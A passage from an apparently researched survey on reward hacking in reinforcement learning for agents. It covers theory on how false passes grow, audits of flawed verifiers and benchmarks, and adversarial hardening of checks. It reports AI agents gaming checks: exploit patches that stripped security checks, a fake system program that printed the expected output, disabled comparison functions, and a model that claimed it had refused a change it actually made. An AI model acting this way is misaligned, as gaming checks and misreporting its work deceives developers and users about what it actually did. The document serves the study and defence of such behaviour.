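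Whether q grows depends on how the groups share the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each group, let s be a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the logarithm of the group's probability rises as that parameter increases. The logarithm of H / G then grows at the rate

A(1 − A) × [ (s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² ]

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The vertical bars mean a list's length. The false share grows exactly when the sum in square brackets is positive.

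Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with the share of passes that are false, because training reinforces false passes in proportion to how often they occur. The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour false passes over correct ones. For example, the invoice agent might learn that confident confirmations pass and clarifying questions don't. If confident confirmations are even more common in its false passes than in its correct rollouts, learning this favours the false passes. If the agent instead learns to copy the account number from the right invoice, that favours correct rollouts, and the term can be negative.

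The simplest case has one task and three possible responses, one from each group. Each response has its own adjustable logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that logit. The leakage term is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. Their sum is positive exactly when q is above one half, so false passes become more likely relative to correct responses if they already make up most of the passes.

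Suppose the agent starts with 10% correct responses, 20% false passes and 70% rejected responses. The equations of Moya and colleagues then lead through these stages:

| Correct | False pass | Rejected | False share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 67% |
| 15% | 37% | 48% | 71% |
| 17% | 57% | 26% | 77% |
| 13% | 80% | 7% | 86% |
| 8% | 90% | 2% | 92% |

The share of passes that are false grows from the start, but correct responses also become more common at first, because both kinds of pass replace rejected responses. Correct responses peak at about 17%, then decline as the growing false share outweighs the rising pass rate. Moya and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" only for this later phase, when reward rises and correctness falls. If training continued forever, correct responses would disappear, whereas an agent that started with 20% correct responses and 10% false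 passes would eventually lose its false passes instead.

The threshold of one half applies to this simple case. A real model uses the same parameters for all its responses, so the threshold can be higher or lower. Moya and colleagues simulated a problem with eight prompts and shared parameters in which the leakage term started at −1 and the hack bias at 4q, which puts the initial threshold at 25%. When 10% of passes were false at the start, correctness kept rising. With 30%, it rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell throughout. They then held the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. Depending on those features, correctness fell early, fell late or kept rising. An audit that only counts false passes can therefore miss part of what determines whether training raises or lowers correctness.

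### What the training record cannot reveal

In the table above, a developer would want to stop training when correct responses reach 17%, but could not identify that moment from the reward, because it keeps rising. Moya and colleagues prove that more detailed logs of the same training run would not solve this problem in general.

The proof compares a world where every response that the check accepts is correct with one where some accepted responses are wrong. The prompts, the check, the starting model and the random choices are the same in both. Since training uses only the check's verdicts, both worlds produce the same responses, rewards and updates. A monitor that reads only this record must give the same answer in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first world or misses the errors in the second.

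Knowing that some passes are false is not enough to identify them. Moya and colleagues consider two more worlds, where the correct responses in one are the false passes in the other. The record is again identical, so any prediction about a particular accepted response is wrong in one of the two worlds. For the same reason, if an automatic correction based on the record reduces false passes in one world, it reduces correct responses in the other. A KL penalty cannot guarantee an improvement either, because it limits how far the model moves without determining which accepted responses it moves towards.

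These results concern guarantees, and they assume that the monitor has no information about the task beyond the check's verdicts. In practice, someone who reads an invoice rollout and finds no payment call knows that the agent did not pay, and can rule out the possibility that the rollout was correct. A second program that looks for the payment call provides the same kind of information.

### Correcting training with audits

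Moya and colleagues use the term "audit" for a trustworthy verdict on an accepted response. For the invoice agent, an accountant could provide this verdict by comparing the ledger with the invoice. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate which parameter changes make false passes more likely, and move the model's parameters in the opposite direction.

Because all responses depend on the same parameters, such a correction can also make correct responses less likely. The researchers therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall pass rate, so any probability taken from false passes goes to correct responses. They prove that, under exact updates, this makes false passes rarer and correct responses more common if the audits cover all the false passes and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. Auditing a random sample of responses can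 replace full coverage on average. For example, if the developer audits a quarter of the accepted responses, each false pass found counts four times. But small samples make the estimate noisy.

They tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each task gave the model six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with two others, so a correct answer had 12 digits. The check read only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten contained an error, so a model that copied the hint got a false pass. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the check would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 rollouts in total, and repeated the training five times. The averages on test prompts were:

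| Model | Passed the check | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted response | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted responses | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The last three rows have nearly the same pass rate, so a developer who saw only that column could not tell the worst model from the best. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them.

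A simpler correction, which did not protect the pass rate, did slightly better in the end, with 98.4% correct under full auditing, so most of the benefit came from the correctness labels. The version that protected the pass rate improved faster, reaching 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

The researchers designed this task to make false passes easy. Fine-tuning had already taught the model to copy the hint, and 56% of its passes were false before GRPO began. The experiment shows how quickly training can amplify a habit that already produces most of the passes. It does not test whether such a habit would emerge during training, or whether one that initially produced only a small minority of passes would become dominant.

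### Where the assumptions break down

Moya and colleagues assume that the check never rejects a correct response. If it does, correctness can fall even while false passes become rarer. Suppose the invoice agent often pays correctly but writes the date as "03-14", which the check rejects. Training makes these payments rarer along with real failures, and total correctness drops if the rejected correct payments decline faster than the accepted ones increase. The condition under which the false share grows still applies among accepted responses. Avoiding false rejections isn't enough to make a check good for training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes coding runs in which a check accepted most correct programs but still provided poor rewards, although each check was used in only one run.

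They also assume that the check and the mix of tasks stay the same. Developers often change both during training, so the theory describes only the periods between changes. A new test can turn a reliable false pass into a rejected response, and a switch to harder tasks can raise the false share before the model changes.

The equations use exact gradients, so each update accounts for every response the model could give, weighted by its probability. Real training uses a sample of those responses. In the simulated problem, replacing the smooth path with separate steps caused errors of only about one percentage point at the largest step size, but those steps still used exact gradients. Sampling makes a bigger difference for rare behaviour, because training cannot directly reinforce a response that the model never produces. A false pass that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts has about a 3% chance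 of appearing in a run of 320 rollouts.

The equations give the direction of change, but a real run may stop before the change becomes noticeable. With the invoice agent's original figures of 5% correct and 9.5% false passes, 60% of the groups of four rollouts with at least one pass have only false passes. In those groups, GRPO gives all the positive advantage to wrong behaviour. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that such groups made up 12 to 14% of the groups with a pass in training runs with real, incomplete test suites. The incomplete tests gave more reward than strict ones, but models trained with either did about equally well on held-out problems, and the researchers detected no growth in exploitation during the runs.

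## Audits that test the checks without training a model

The calculations above take a check's false-pass rate as given, but an audit can measure it. The auditor collects rollouts known to have failed, runs the check on them and records the fraction that pass. Running the check on rollouts known to have succeeded and recording the fraction that fail gives the false-rejection rate. An audit doesn't require training a model, so a developer can do one before spending money on training with the check.

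Most of the work is in collecting failed rollouts. For the invoice agent, an auditor could write some by hand, or take a correct rollout and change a digit of the account number. The auditor could also have a language model search for ways to fool the check, or record real attempts and ask an accountant which ones failed. The measured rate depends on the mix of failures collected, so two careful audits of the same check can give very different numbers.

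### Tool calls with planted errors

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Jaideep Ray audited small checks for tool calls, mathematical answers and code. The tool calls were in JSON, a text format that labels each value with a name, called a key. A program generated 500 wrong calls to three toy tools, which scheduled events, sent emails and ran searches. Ray began with a check that only looked for the required keys, then added one test at a time. Each row of this table keeps the tests above it:

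| Test added to the check | Wrong calls that still pass (of 500) |
|---|---|
| Required keys are present | 437 |
| Tool name is right | 374 |
| Argument values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No key appears twice | 62 |
| Output is exactly one JSON object | 0 |

The last two tests catch errors that are easy to overlook. A payment call could contain the key "amount" twice, once with 1240 and once with 12400. Many JSON parsers keep only one value without reporting an error, so the check might read the right amount while the bank's software reads the wrong one. Until the final test, the check searched the output for a JSON object and ignored the text around it, so a call quoted mid-sentence could pass.

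Ray lists eight kinds of error, and the counts fall in steps of about one eighth or three eighths of 500, so each new test probably caught every error of one or more kinds. Checking argument values helped most because it caught about three kinds.

The table is a useful guide to which test catches which error. It doesn't show how often checks in real use go wrong, because the tasks are toys and Ray planted the bugs, then generated wrong calls that would trigger them. The zero in the last row has the same limitation, since Ray also wrote the strict check. In a further experiment, an automatic search given only the buggy check's verdicts found a false pass within two tries in 98 of 100 trials. Picking wrong calls at random would do about as well, since 87% of them pass.

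Ray also tested software that developers use. jsonschema, a program that tests whether JSON data has a required structure, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not parse any of the 80 strings, so it never compared a call with the required structure. The set also contained no correct calls, so a program that rejects everything would have scored the same. Ray therefore recommends reporting coverage, the share of cases that the check could parse, next to the error rates.

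### Doing nothing, and almost doing the task

The simplest failed rollout is one in which the agent does nothing. Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, and it passed 6% of the retail tasks. As mentioned earlier, it also passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The researchers also point out that an agent could pass a few more tasks by writing out the entire database, because on another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the reply only has to contain some text from the database.

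Developers have since corrected or removed many τ-bench tasks. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version hosted at Princeton, keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and leaves out tasks with wrong answer keys, keys that break the airline's policy, or unclear instructions. Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, has corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks, many of them after an audit by Amazon.

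These repairs mostly change what the agent is supposed to do. They don't help the check distinguish a justified refusal from silence. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) audited 146 airline and banking tasks from a version of τ²-bench that includes banking tasks added in March 2026. The reference solution leaves the database unchanged on 24 of the airline tasks, and an empty rollout still gets full marks on 23 of those. The original 38% came to 19 tasks, so the problem has not shrunk. Correcting an answer key can even make it worse. If the old key cancelled a flight against policy, the new key leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing now matches it.

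Zhang and colleagues also created failures that are harder to spot by removing one step from each reference solution or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. On 89 of the 146 tasks, the check rejected the empty rollout and all of these near misses. On another 33, it rejected the empty rollout but accepted at least one near miss, rejecting 53% of them on average. No check rejected a correct solution when the researchers added something harmless to it, such as an extra lookup.

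An audit of this kind assumes that the tools work as described. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a τ²-bench tool that does not. The tool adds mobile data to a customer's phone line, and its description says the line must be active, but the code that enforces this is disabled. A call for a suspended line added 40 gigabytes and created an $80 bill. The researchers built 1,120 rollouts that add data to suspended lines. The check rewarded all of them, but failed them after the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers the fault, so an auditor who only modifies those solutions could easily miss it.

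### Grading real attempts again

Agents may not make the mistakes that auditors invent, so another approach is to compare the check's results on real rollouts with those of a more thorough check. Banerjee and colleagues did this by adding checks one at a time on their 555 business tasks. Grading only the reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for four agents. Requiring the right tool calls removed 8 to 9 of those points, or 45 to 50 tasks per agent. A missing or wrong call was also the most common reason for failure across all sixteen agents in the study.

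The comparison shows that the same rollouts can score about ten points higher or lower depending on the check. The difference of 10.5 to 11 points is not the share of tasks with a false pass. Only 402 of the 555 tasks set any requirement for the reply, so the others pass automatically when only the reply is checked. The full set of checks can also be wrong. It may reject an agent that reached the goal with different calls, and it may miss some errors because only 200 tasks include a test of the final state.

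*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the official verdicts of four tool-use benchmarks with more thorough human reviews. Three experts reviewed 496 rollouts, which took about eleven minutes per task, and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). The worst program check was in BFCL v4, which compares tool calls and simulated data with a reference and gave the wrong verdict on 40 of 200 tasks.

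The audit found three false passes and eight false rejections on 112 τ²-bench tasks. In one false pass, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without returning anything. The check accepted the unchanged database, so a real agent got the same undeserved credit as the empty rollouts. In one false rejection, a user cancelled two bookings and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check searched the reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled bookings.

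False rejections outnumber false passes here, while the audit in *Veritas* found only false passes on τ²-bench. The methods explain much of the difference. *Veritas* spoiled correct solutions, which created many opportunities for a false pass. It tested for false rejections only by making harmless additions to the reference solution, but real agents depart from that solution in many other ways.

### Software tests that accept wrong repairs

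When an agent repairs software, the check usually runs a set of tests on the changed code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) gave a language model the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct repair, and had it write patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct repair on the same inputs, and counted the patch as an exploit only if the two behaved differently.

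An exploit passed the tests on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports. An earlier version of the paper counted 14 tasks (28.6%), but on three of them the only patches that passed were the correct repair. The exploits were often crude. For example, one patch set security options only for the exact file names in the test.

The result depends heavily on the attacking model. The 22.4% came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. When Rajan hid the correct repair from the newer model, a setup closer to the situation of an agent in training, the figure fell to 32.0%. In that setup, nearly a third of the passing patches were the correct repair, so counting every pass as an exploit would have greatly overstated the number of exploits.

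A patch that behaves differently from the reference is not always wrong, either. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rates to 8.2% for the older attacker and 21.8% for the newer one. Estimates of how many of the same 49 sets of tests are exploitable can therefore be as low as 8% or as high as 58%, depending on the attacker and on which differences count. Rajan also attacked R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, and found that exploits passed on 2 to 4 of 16 tasks. The exact count is uncertain because the attacker's own descriptions suggested that some of the passing patches were correct.

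Rajan examined real training data, with no attacker trying to fool the tests. The data were 5,016 rollouts used to fine-tune a coding agent called SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the correct repair, and 169 of them gave a different result from it on an input described in the bug report. A language model reviewed these 169 and judged 60 to be wrong repairs, or 6.9% of the patches run. The share is 6.4% if a second model must agree, and 10.5% if either model's judgement is enough. One wrong repair removed security checks from a login service, and another treated the exact path used in the test as a special case. A wider search later raised the number of wrong repairs to 324, so filtering with these tests had let hundreds of false passes into the agent's training data.

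### Correct work that checks reject

False rejections get less attention, perhaps because they can't inflate a score. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in programs that compare a model's mathematical answer with a reference. They had GPT-4o label 8,000 answers to problems from four training datasets. Two people labelled a sample of 200, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

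The researchers tested three popular checking programs on answers from a strong reasoning model. Precision, the share of passing answers that are right, was above 99% for all three. Recall, the share of right answers that pass, averaged only 86% and fell to 78% on the most difficult dataset. Such programs apply fixed rules about which expressions are equal, so they may not recognise that "180 minutes" matches a reference answer of "3 hours".

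People had selected these datasets because their short answers should be easy to check. Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solve harder problems whose answers the rules handle badly. A strong model's wrong programs can also be more likely to pass. Both error rates can therefore rise as an agent improves, even if nobody changes the check.

Tasks that involve changing files or records can be done correctly in many more ways than questions with short answers. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, another collection of software repairs for training. Language models looked for details that the tests required but the task description did not. For each suspected detail, a coding agent wrote a repair that followed the description but differed from the reference repair on that point, then ran the tests. The tests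 rejected such a repair on 1,091 tasks (48%), and two families of models agreed on 963 of these. Anyone can reproduce the rejections, but the models judged whether each alternative repair was valid.

Making a check stricter often means that it accepts fewer exploits but rejects more correct work. Rajan asked a language model to write extra tests that would block the exploits. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 also rejected the correct repair, so adding them all would have made the tasks impossible. Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark with stricter tests of the final state and compared its results with experts' judgments on 420 rollouts. The benchmark made 19 errors, all of them false rejections.

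Ray's comparison of two mathematics checkers is a milder case. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, but math-verify also accepted 10 of 60 wrong ones, while a stricter checker built on the algebra software SymPy accepted none. The stricter checker could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so a model that writes correct answers in unusual formats would probably lose reward under it. Whether the ten false passes were wrong is also debatable, because they contained the right value but broke Ray's rule that it be marked as the final answer.

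The trade-off between rejecting correct work and passing failed work is hardest to avoid when a revised check still uses the same evidence. A call-matching check for the invoice could accept more date formats, but it would still pass a payment that the bank refused. A check that reads the ledger can accept any date format and still reject the refused payment.

### Why a loose check need not be a gamed one

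An audit shows what an agent could exploit, but not whether a trained agent will exploit it. Results on DeepSWE, a recent software benchmark, show that the two can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues deleted one piece at a time from each correct patch, and on 36 of 106 tasks an incomplete patch still got full marks. Rajan's attacker, with one attempt in each of two settings, found exploits on 9 of 112 tasks. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models but could confirm only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. That count is a lower bound, and it comes from evaluating models after training. Agents that earn reward from the same tests over thousands of rollouts might exploit the flaws far more often.

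Checks can still accept wrong results even when an agent fails to cheat them. On a set of scientific tasks, an agent that Rajan instructed to cheat passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. But when Rajan corrupted correct outputs, for example by scaling the numbers, 5 of 40 checks accepted clearly wrong results. The agent had looked for shortcuts, while these loopholes were tolerances that were too wide and values that the checks never read.

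Even an audit's ranking of checks can be misleading. Huang and colleagues also tested language models as judges of mathematical answers. Training a model specifically to judge made it more accurate on the collected answers but easier to game when they used it to reward another model. The collected answers came from models that had never been rewarded for fooling the judge.

An audited false-pass rate can also go out of date during training. The actual rate rises if training makes a repeatable false pass more common, or if the agent learns to avoid only the failures that the check catches. Suppose an invoice check catches every missing date but passes every payment to the wrong account. As the agent learns to include the date, wrong accounts make up more of its remaining failures, so the rate rises. An audit can reveal this loophole, but not whether the agent will also learn to copy the right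 account number.

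## How checks of the final state are built, and how often they err

To build a check of the final state, a developer has to decide which records to compare and which changes to allow. A mistake in either can make the check pass a failed attempt or reject a successful one.

### A check for the invoice task

The usual method is to copy the database before the agent starts, list what must change and what must not, run the agent, and compare the result with the copy. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, built such a comparison to measure the damage that agents do to business databases. Every rollout starts from a fresh database, and a program saves the complete final state before the test system deletes it. The program matches rows by their ID, so one new payment appears as one new row. It ignores a short list of columns that differ between identical runs. Khurdi found these by replaying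 the same actions on separately prepared databases, and only clock times differed. The list should be short because the check would miss a real change in any column it ignores.

For invoice 308, the check could look like this:

```
before = copy of all tables, made before the agent starts
after  = copy of all tables, made once the bank has processed
         every payment
new    = payments in "after" whose ID is not in "before"
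```

PASS only if:
  1. "new" contains exactly one payment
  2. it went to account 55-201, for $1,240, on 14 March
  3. the bank lists it as completed
  4. every payment in "before" is the same in "after"
  5. nothing else changed, except that
       - the balance fell by $1,240
       - invoice 308 now has the status "paid"
       - the access log has new entries
```

Conditions 1 and 4 enforce the rule that the agent makes no other payment. Condition 1 catches an agent that pays twice after a dropped connection, and condition 4 catches one that edits or deletes an old payment. Condition 5 covers changes nobody thought of, such as a new email address for the supplier, because it forbids every change that isn't on the list. The program doesn't read the agent's reply, so the developer still needs a separate check that the agent reported the payment truthfully.

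If the bank is slow, the program can wait and read the ledger again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* points out that repeating the check is safe only if the check changes nothing.

The check also has to read the bank's own ledger. Otherwise, an agent could pass by saving a spreadsheet that lists the payment. *StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate desktop programs, guards against this by having a separate model inspect the file or database named in the task when the agent tries to finish. This model is not given the agent's messages, and it rejects evidence that appears only in a side file the agent made.

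*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task has a list of conditions that the final state must meet and a separate list of writes that the user authorised. A program replays the agent's successful writes on the starting state, tests the conditions, and reports every write that isn't on the list. The formula for this last step compares sets, which don't record repetition, so taken literally it would miss a second reply to the same email if the first was authorised. A check on payments therefore has to count them, as condition 1 does.

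Eleven models met the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 rollouts, but 12.8% of those successes included an unauthorised write. A check that tested only the goal would have passed those rollouts too. The rate is high partly because 45 of the tasks are ambiguous and the agent should ask a question first, so any write is a violation. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successes included an unauthorised write.

Side effects like these are easy to miss when trying out a check, because they don't happen every time. Khurdi ran each of 20 tasks at least eight times per model and never found a model that did damage on every run of a task. For the model-task pairs that produced damage in the development runs, a single run would have shown no damage 80% of the time. One family of models also stated that it had refused to make a change that required a board's approval, and only the database showed that it had made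 the change.

### Failing at the start and passing on the reference

Developers who need thousands of checks have language models write them, and then need a way to discard the bad ones. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent on an agent that operates a computer through its screen, starts with a basic test. If R is the check, E₀ the untouched starting state and E* a state in which the task is complete, then

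R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

One model builds the starting state and the completed state. Another model writes the check from the task description, without seeing how the first model completed the task, so that the check doesn't just describe one solution.

This test removes checks that always pass, always fail or crash, but not weak ones. The invoice payment could be checked in three ways. The loose check requires only a new payment of $1,240, the second is the program above, and the exact check requires the whole database to match the reference completion.

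| Final state | Correct verdict | Loose | Program above | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched start | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Reference completion | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| $1,240 paid to a stranger | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Correct payment made twice | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Payment dated correctly but made after the agent asked the bank to resend a lost statement | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** |

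All three checks pass the basic test, because it uses only the first two rows. The last row shows that the program above can also err. If the bank records the statement request in a table that condition 5 doesn't exempt, the check rejects a correct payment. The reference completion and the check can also contain the same mistake. If both models interpret "payable to account 55-201" as the account to pay from, the check will accept the incorrect reference completion.

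UI-Mate therefore has a second stage that tests for both kinds of error. It first splits the check's verdict into a separate result for each requirement. It then alters a successful final state to make a plausible but wrong one, which the check must reject. It also constructs a different but legitimate completion, which the check must accept. Real rollouts provide further cases, such as an application that stores a correct result in an unexpected form.

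When a check fails, the system tries a limited number of times to repair the task. A repair can change the check, the set-up, the reference completion or, if the request was ambiguous, its wording. After each repair, the system runs the basic test and the altered states again, and it undoes changes that fix one problem but create another. Tasks go into training only if there is evidence that their checks accept correct final states and reject incorrect ones.

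The trained agent fully completed 41.0% of 100 long office tasks, 17.7 percentage points more than the model it started from. This gain came from the whole training process, including fine-tuning on filtered rollouts, so we can't tell from it how often the checks were wrong or how much the second stage helped.

### Comparing checks with a second opinion

In *WEFT*, Mao, He and colleagues (2026) generated 11,884 long tasks for tool-use agents and the simulated services the agents call. Their checks examine both the values that tools return and any changes to the database or the agent's files. Because a tool can report success without doing anything, they test each simulated tool before using it. After an update, they look for the change in the stored data and read it back.

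For each task, a model writes a program and a rubric of written criteria. The program tests the steps of the task separately, and a rollout's score is the fraction of tests it passes. A language model can also score the rollout using the rubric. When the two scores disagree, another model looks for the cause and revises the check, the service or the task, depending on which is at fault. New rollouts then test the revision.

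Three rounds of revision raised the trained model's scores on three benchmarks by 3.65 to 5.25 points, with the tasks and the number of rollouts held fixed. The tool-call error rate in the selected training rollouts fell from 1.76% to 0.96%. The rounds revised services and tasks as well as checks, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from better checks.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers filtered the checks. They took 5,000 pairs of a task and a check, collected 16 rollouts for each pair, and scored every rollout twice, once with the check and once with a language model using the rubric. They kept the 1,954 pairs (39%) whose two sets of scores were sufficiently correlated. Some of the rejected checks may have been correct, because the language model also makes mistakes, and a correlation can't be computed if all 16 rollouts get the same score. A faulty check can also pass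 this filter. If it scores every rollout 0.2 too high, its scores still correlate perfectly with the correct ones.

The filter required 80,000 rollouts before training began. During training, the reward came only from the programs, which run outside the agent's reach.

### Looking for evidence after the agent stops

Some programs don't keep their state in a database that a check can easily query. If an agent changes a setting deep in a menu, its last screenshots may not show the change. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that opens the application and inspects its state after the agent has stopped.

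The verifier consists of two models, a judge and a probe. The judge, a small model, reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots, then writes a few criteria and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any are unresolved and none are violated, it sends the unresolved ones to the probe, which clicks through the application for up to 15 steps and returns what it finds. The judge can call the probe twice.

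A judge's requests can affect whether it reaches a verdict. In one task, the agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, requested a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. The trained judge instructed the probe to find a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to prove failure.

Wang and colleagues trained the judge by comparing its verdicts with those of existing program checks. A correct verdict received a reward of 1.0 if the judge hadn't used the probe to look inside the application, and 0.7 if it had. A wrong verdict received −0.7 without the probe and −0.3 with it, so the judge learned to look further when it was likely to be wrong. Its verdicts agreed with the program checks on 82.0% of rollouts from desktop tasks, 77.5% from phone tasks and 62.75% from web tasks, an average of 74.1%. Untrained judges,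 from a small model to GPT-5.4, averaged 68 to 70%. When the trained judge couldn't use the probe, agreement on desktop tasks was only 74.1%.

The researchers then used the verdicts as rewards to train an agent. The share of tasks it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. On tasks that involved several applications, which it had not trained on, the share rose from 17.6% to 23.0%. These gains amount to only nine more tasks out of 280 and four more out of 74.

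During this training, the judge disagreed with the program checks on 18.6% of rollouts. Its false-rejection rate was 4.6%, compared with 10.0% for the same model without judge training. If the program checks were right, at least 13% of all verdicts were false passes, because false rejections and undecided verdicts can explain at most 5 of the 18.6 points. A verifier that can look for more evidence may still do so too rarely. This judge used the probe on only about 4% of rollouts, so most of its verdicts rested on screenshots.

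### A model as judge when no state can be read

A developer can't read the database of a live shopping website, so a check has to rely on what the agent did and what appeared on its screen. A language model usually has to interpret that evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier, a judge built for such tasks.

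The verifier writes its criteria from the task alone, before seeing the rollout. When a model wrote and scored criteria in one step, it tended to invent criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. The verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, so it is less likely to miss a brief error message halfway through a long rollout. A separate pass looks for unrequested side effects, such as a warranty added to the shopping cart. The verifier gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page can score well and still fail the verdict.

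Rosset and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on two sets of rollouts. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Judge | Rollouts | False-pass rate | False-rejection rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 140, internal | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |
| Universal Verifier | 106, external | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |
| WebJudge | 140, internal | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
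| WebJudge | 106, external | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebVoyager's judge | 140, internal | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager's judge | 106, external | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |

The two older judges used older models. Switching them to GPT-5.2 lowered their false-pass rates, but on the internal set it also made them reject many more successes. Two people labelling the external rollouts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, which is about how well the Universal Verifier agreed with people.

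The 8% false-pass rate is probably a better guide than the 1%, because the researchers developed the verifier on the internal set. The accuracy and error rates imply that the agent succeeded on only about a sixth of the external rollouts, so even an 8% rate means that more than a third of the verifier's passes there were false. The verifier also rejected nearly a third of the successes. An agent that earns reward from a judge may learn to fool it, which would raise the false-pass rate further.

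Human annotators also make mistakes when judging these tasks. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

### Attacking a check and repairing it

Even a check that reads the final state can be easy to fool if the agent controls what the check reads. In one command-line task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the check ran a standard program that lists them. Agents passed by replacing that program with a script that printed the three expected lines.

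*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find and close such loopholes. One model, the hacker, tries to pass the check without doing the task. A second, the fixer, changes the check to block the trick. A third, the solver, then attempts the task without cheating, and the system keeps the change only if the solver passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the check's code, which helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might find without seeing the code.

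On KernelBench, where agents write fast code for graphics processors, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attacks before the repairs and in none afterwards. On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, its attack success rate fell from 39% to 17%. But the share of honest attempts that the Terminal Bench checks accepted also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer had added a comparison with one reference calculation, which ruled out legitimate variations.

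In the KernelBench run, the final check stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt by two strong models. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. The fixer blocked a standard function for loading custom code, which the task instructions recommend but the reference solution doesn't use. The check therefore still accepted the reference. After the researchers had the fixer relax two of its defences, 98% and 92% of the two models' honest attempts passed, and the attacks still failed.

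Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, improved the method by isolating the check and testing each repair more thoroughly. They copy only the agent's listed output files to a separate machine, where the check runs with its own tools, so a program replaced on the agent's machine has no effect unless it is among the copied files. To test a repair, a model reviews it for weakened requirements, a program replays all the known good solutions, and a solver attempts the task from scratch. The solver's attempt caught a repair that accepted all 11 known solutions to one task but left out a file that a new solution needed.

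A small model from OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Luna, repaired the checks for 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5 attacked them:

| Version of the checks | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed when the attacker can read the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Isolated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
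| Isolated and repaired, without testing the repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Isolation alone stopped more than half of the ordinary attacks without harming honest work. Repairing the checks stopped more than half of the remaining attacks. When the repairs were not tested, the checks were slightly harder to attack but rejected about a fifth of the honest attempts that the tested version accepted.

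Repeating the cycle also helped. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and repaired each check only once, without testing the repairs, attackers that could read the code succeeded 72.5% of the time. In one task, the hacker disabled a comparison function, then overwrote its replacement, and later made up answers for the test cases and skipped tests. Each later trick appeared only after the fixer had blocked an earlier one.

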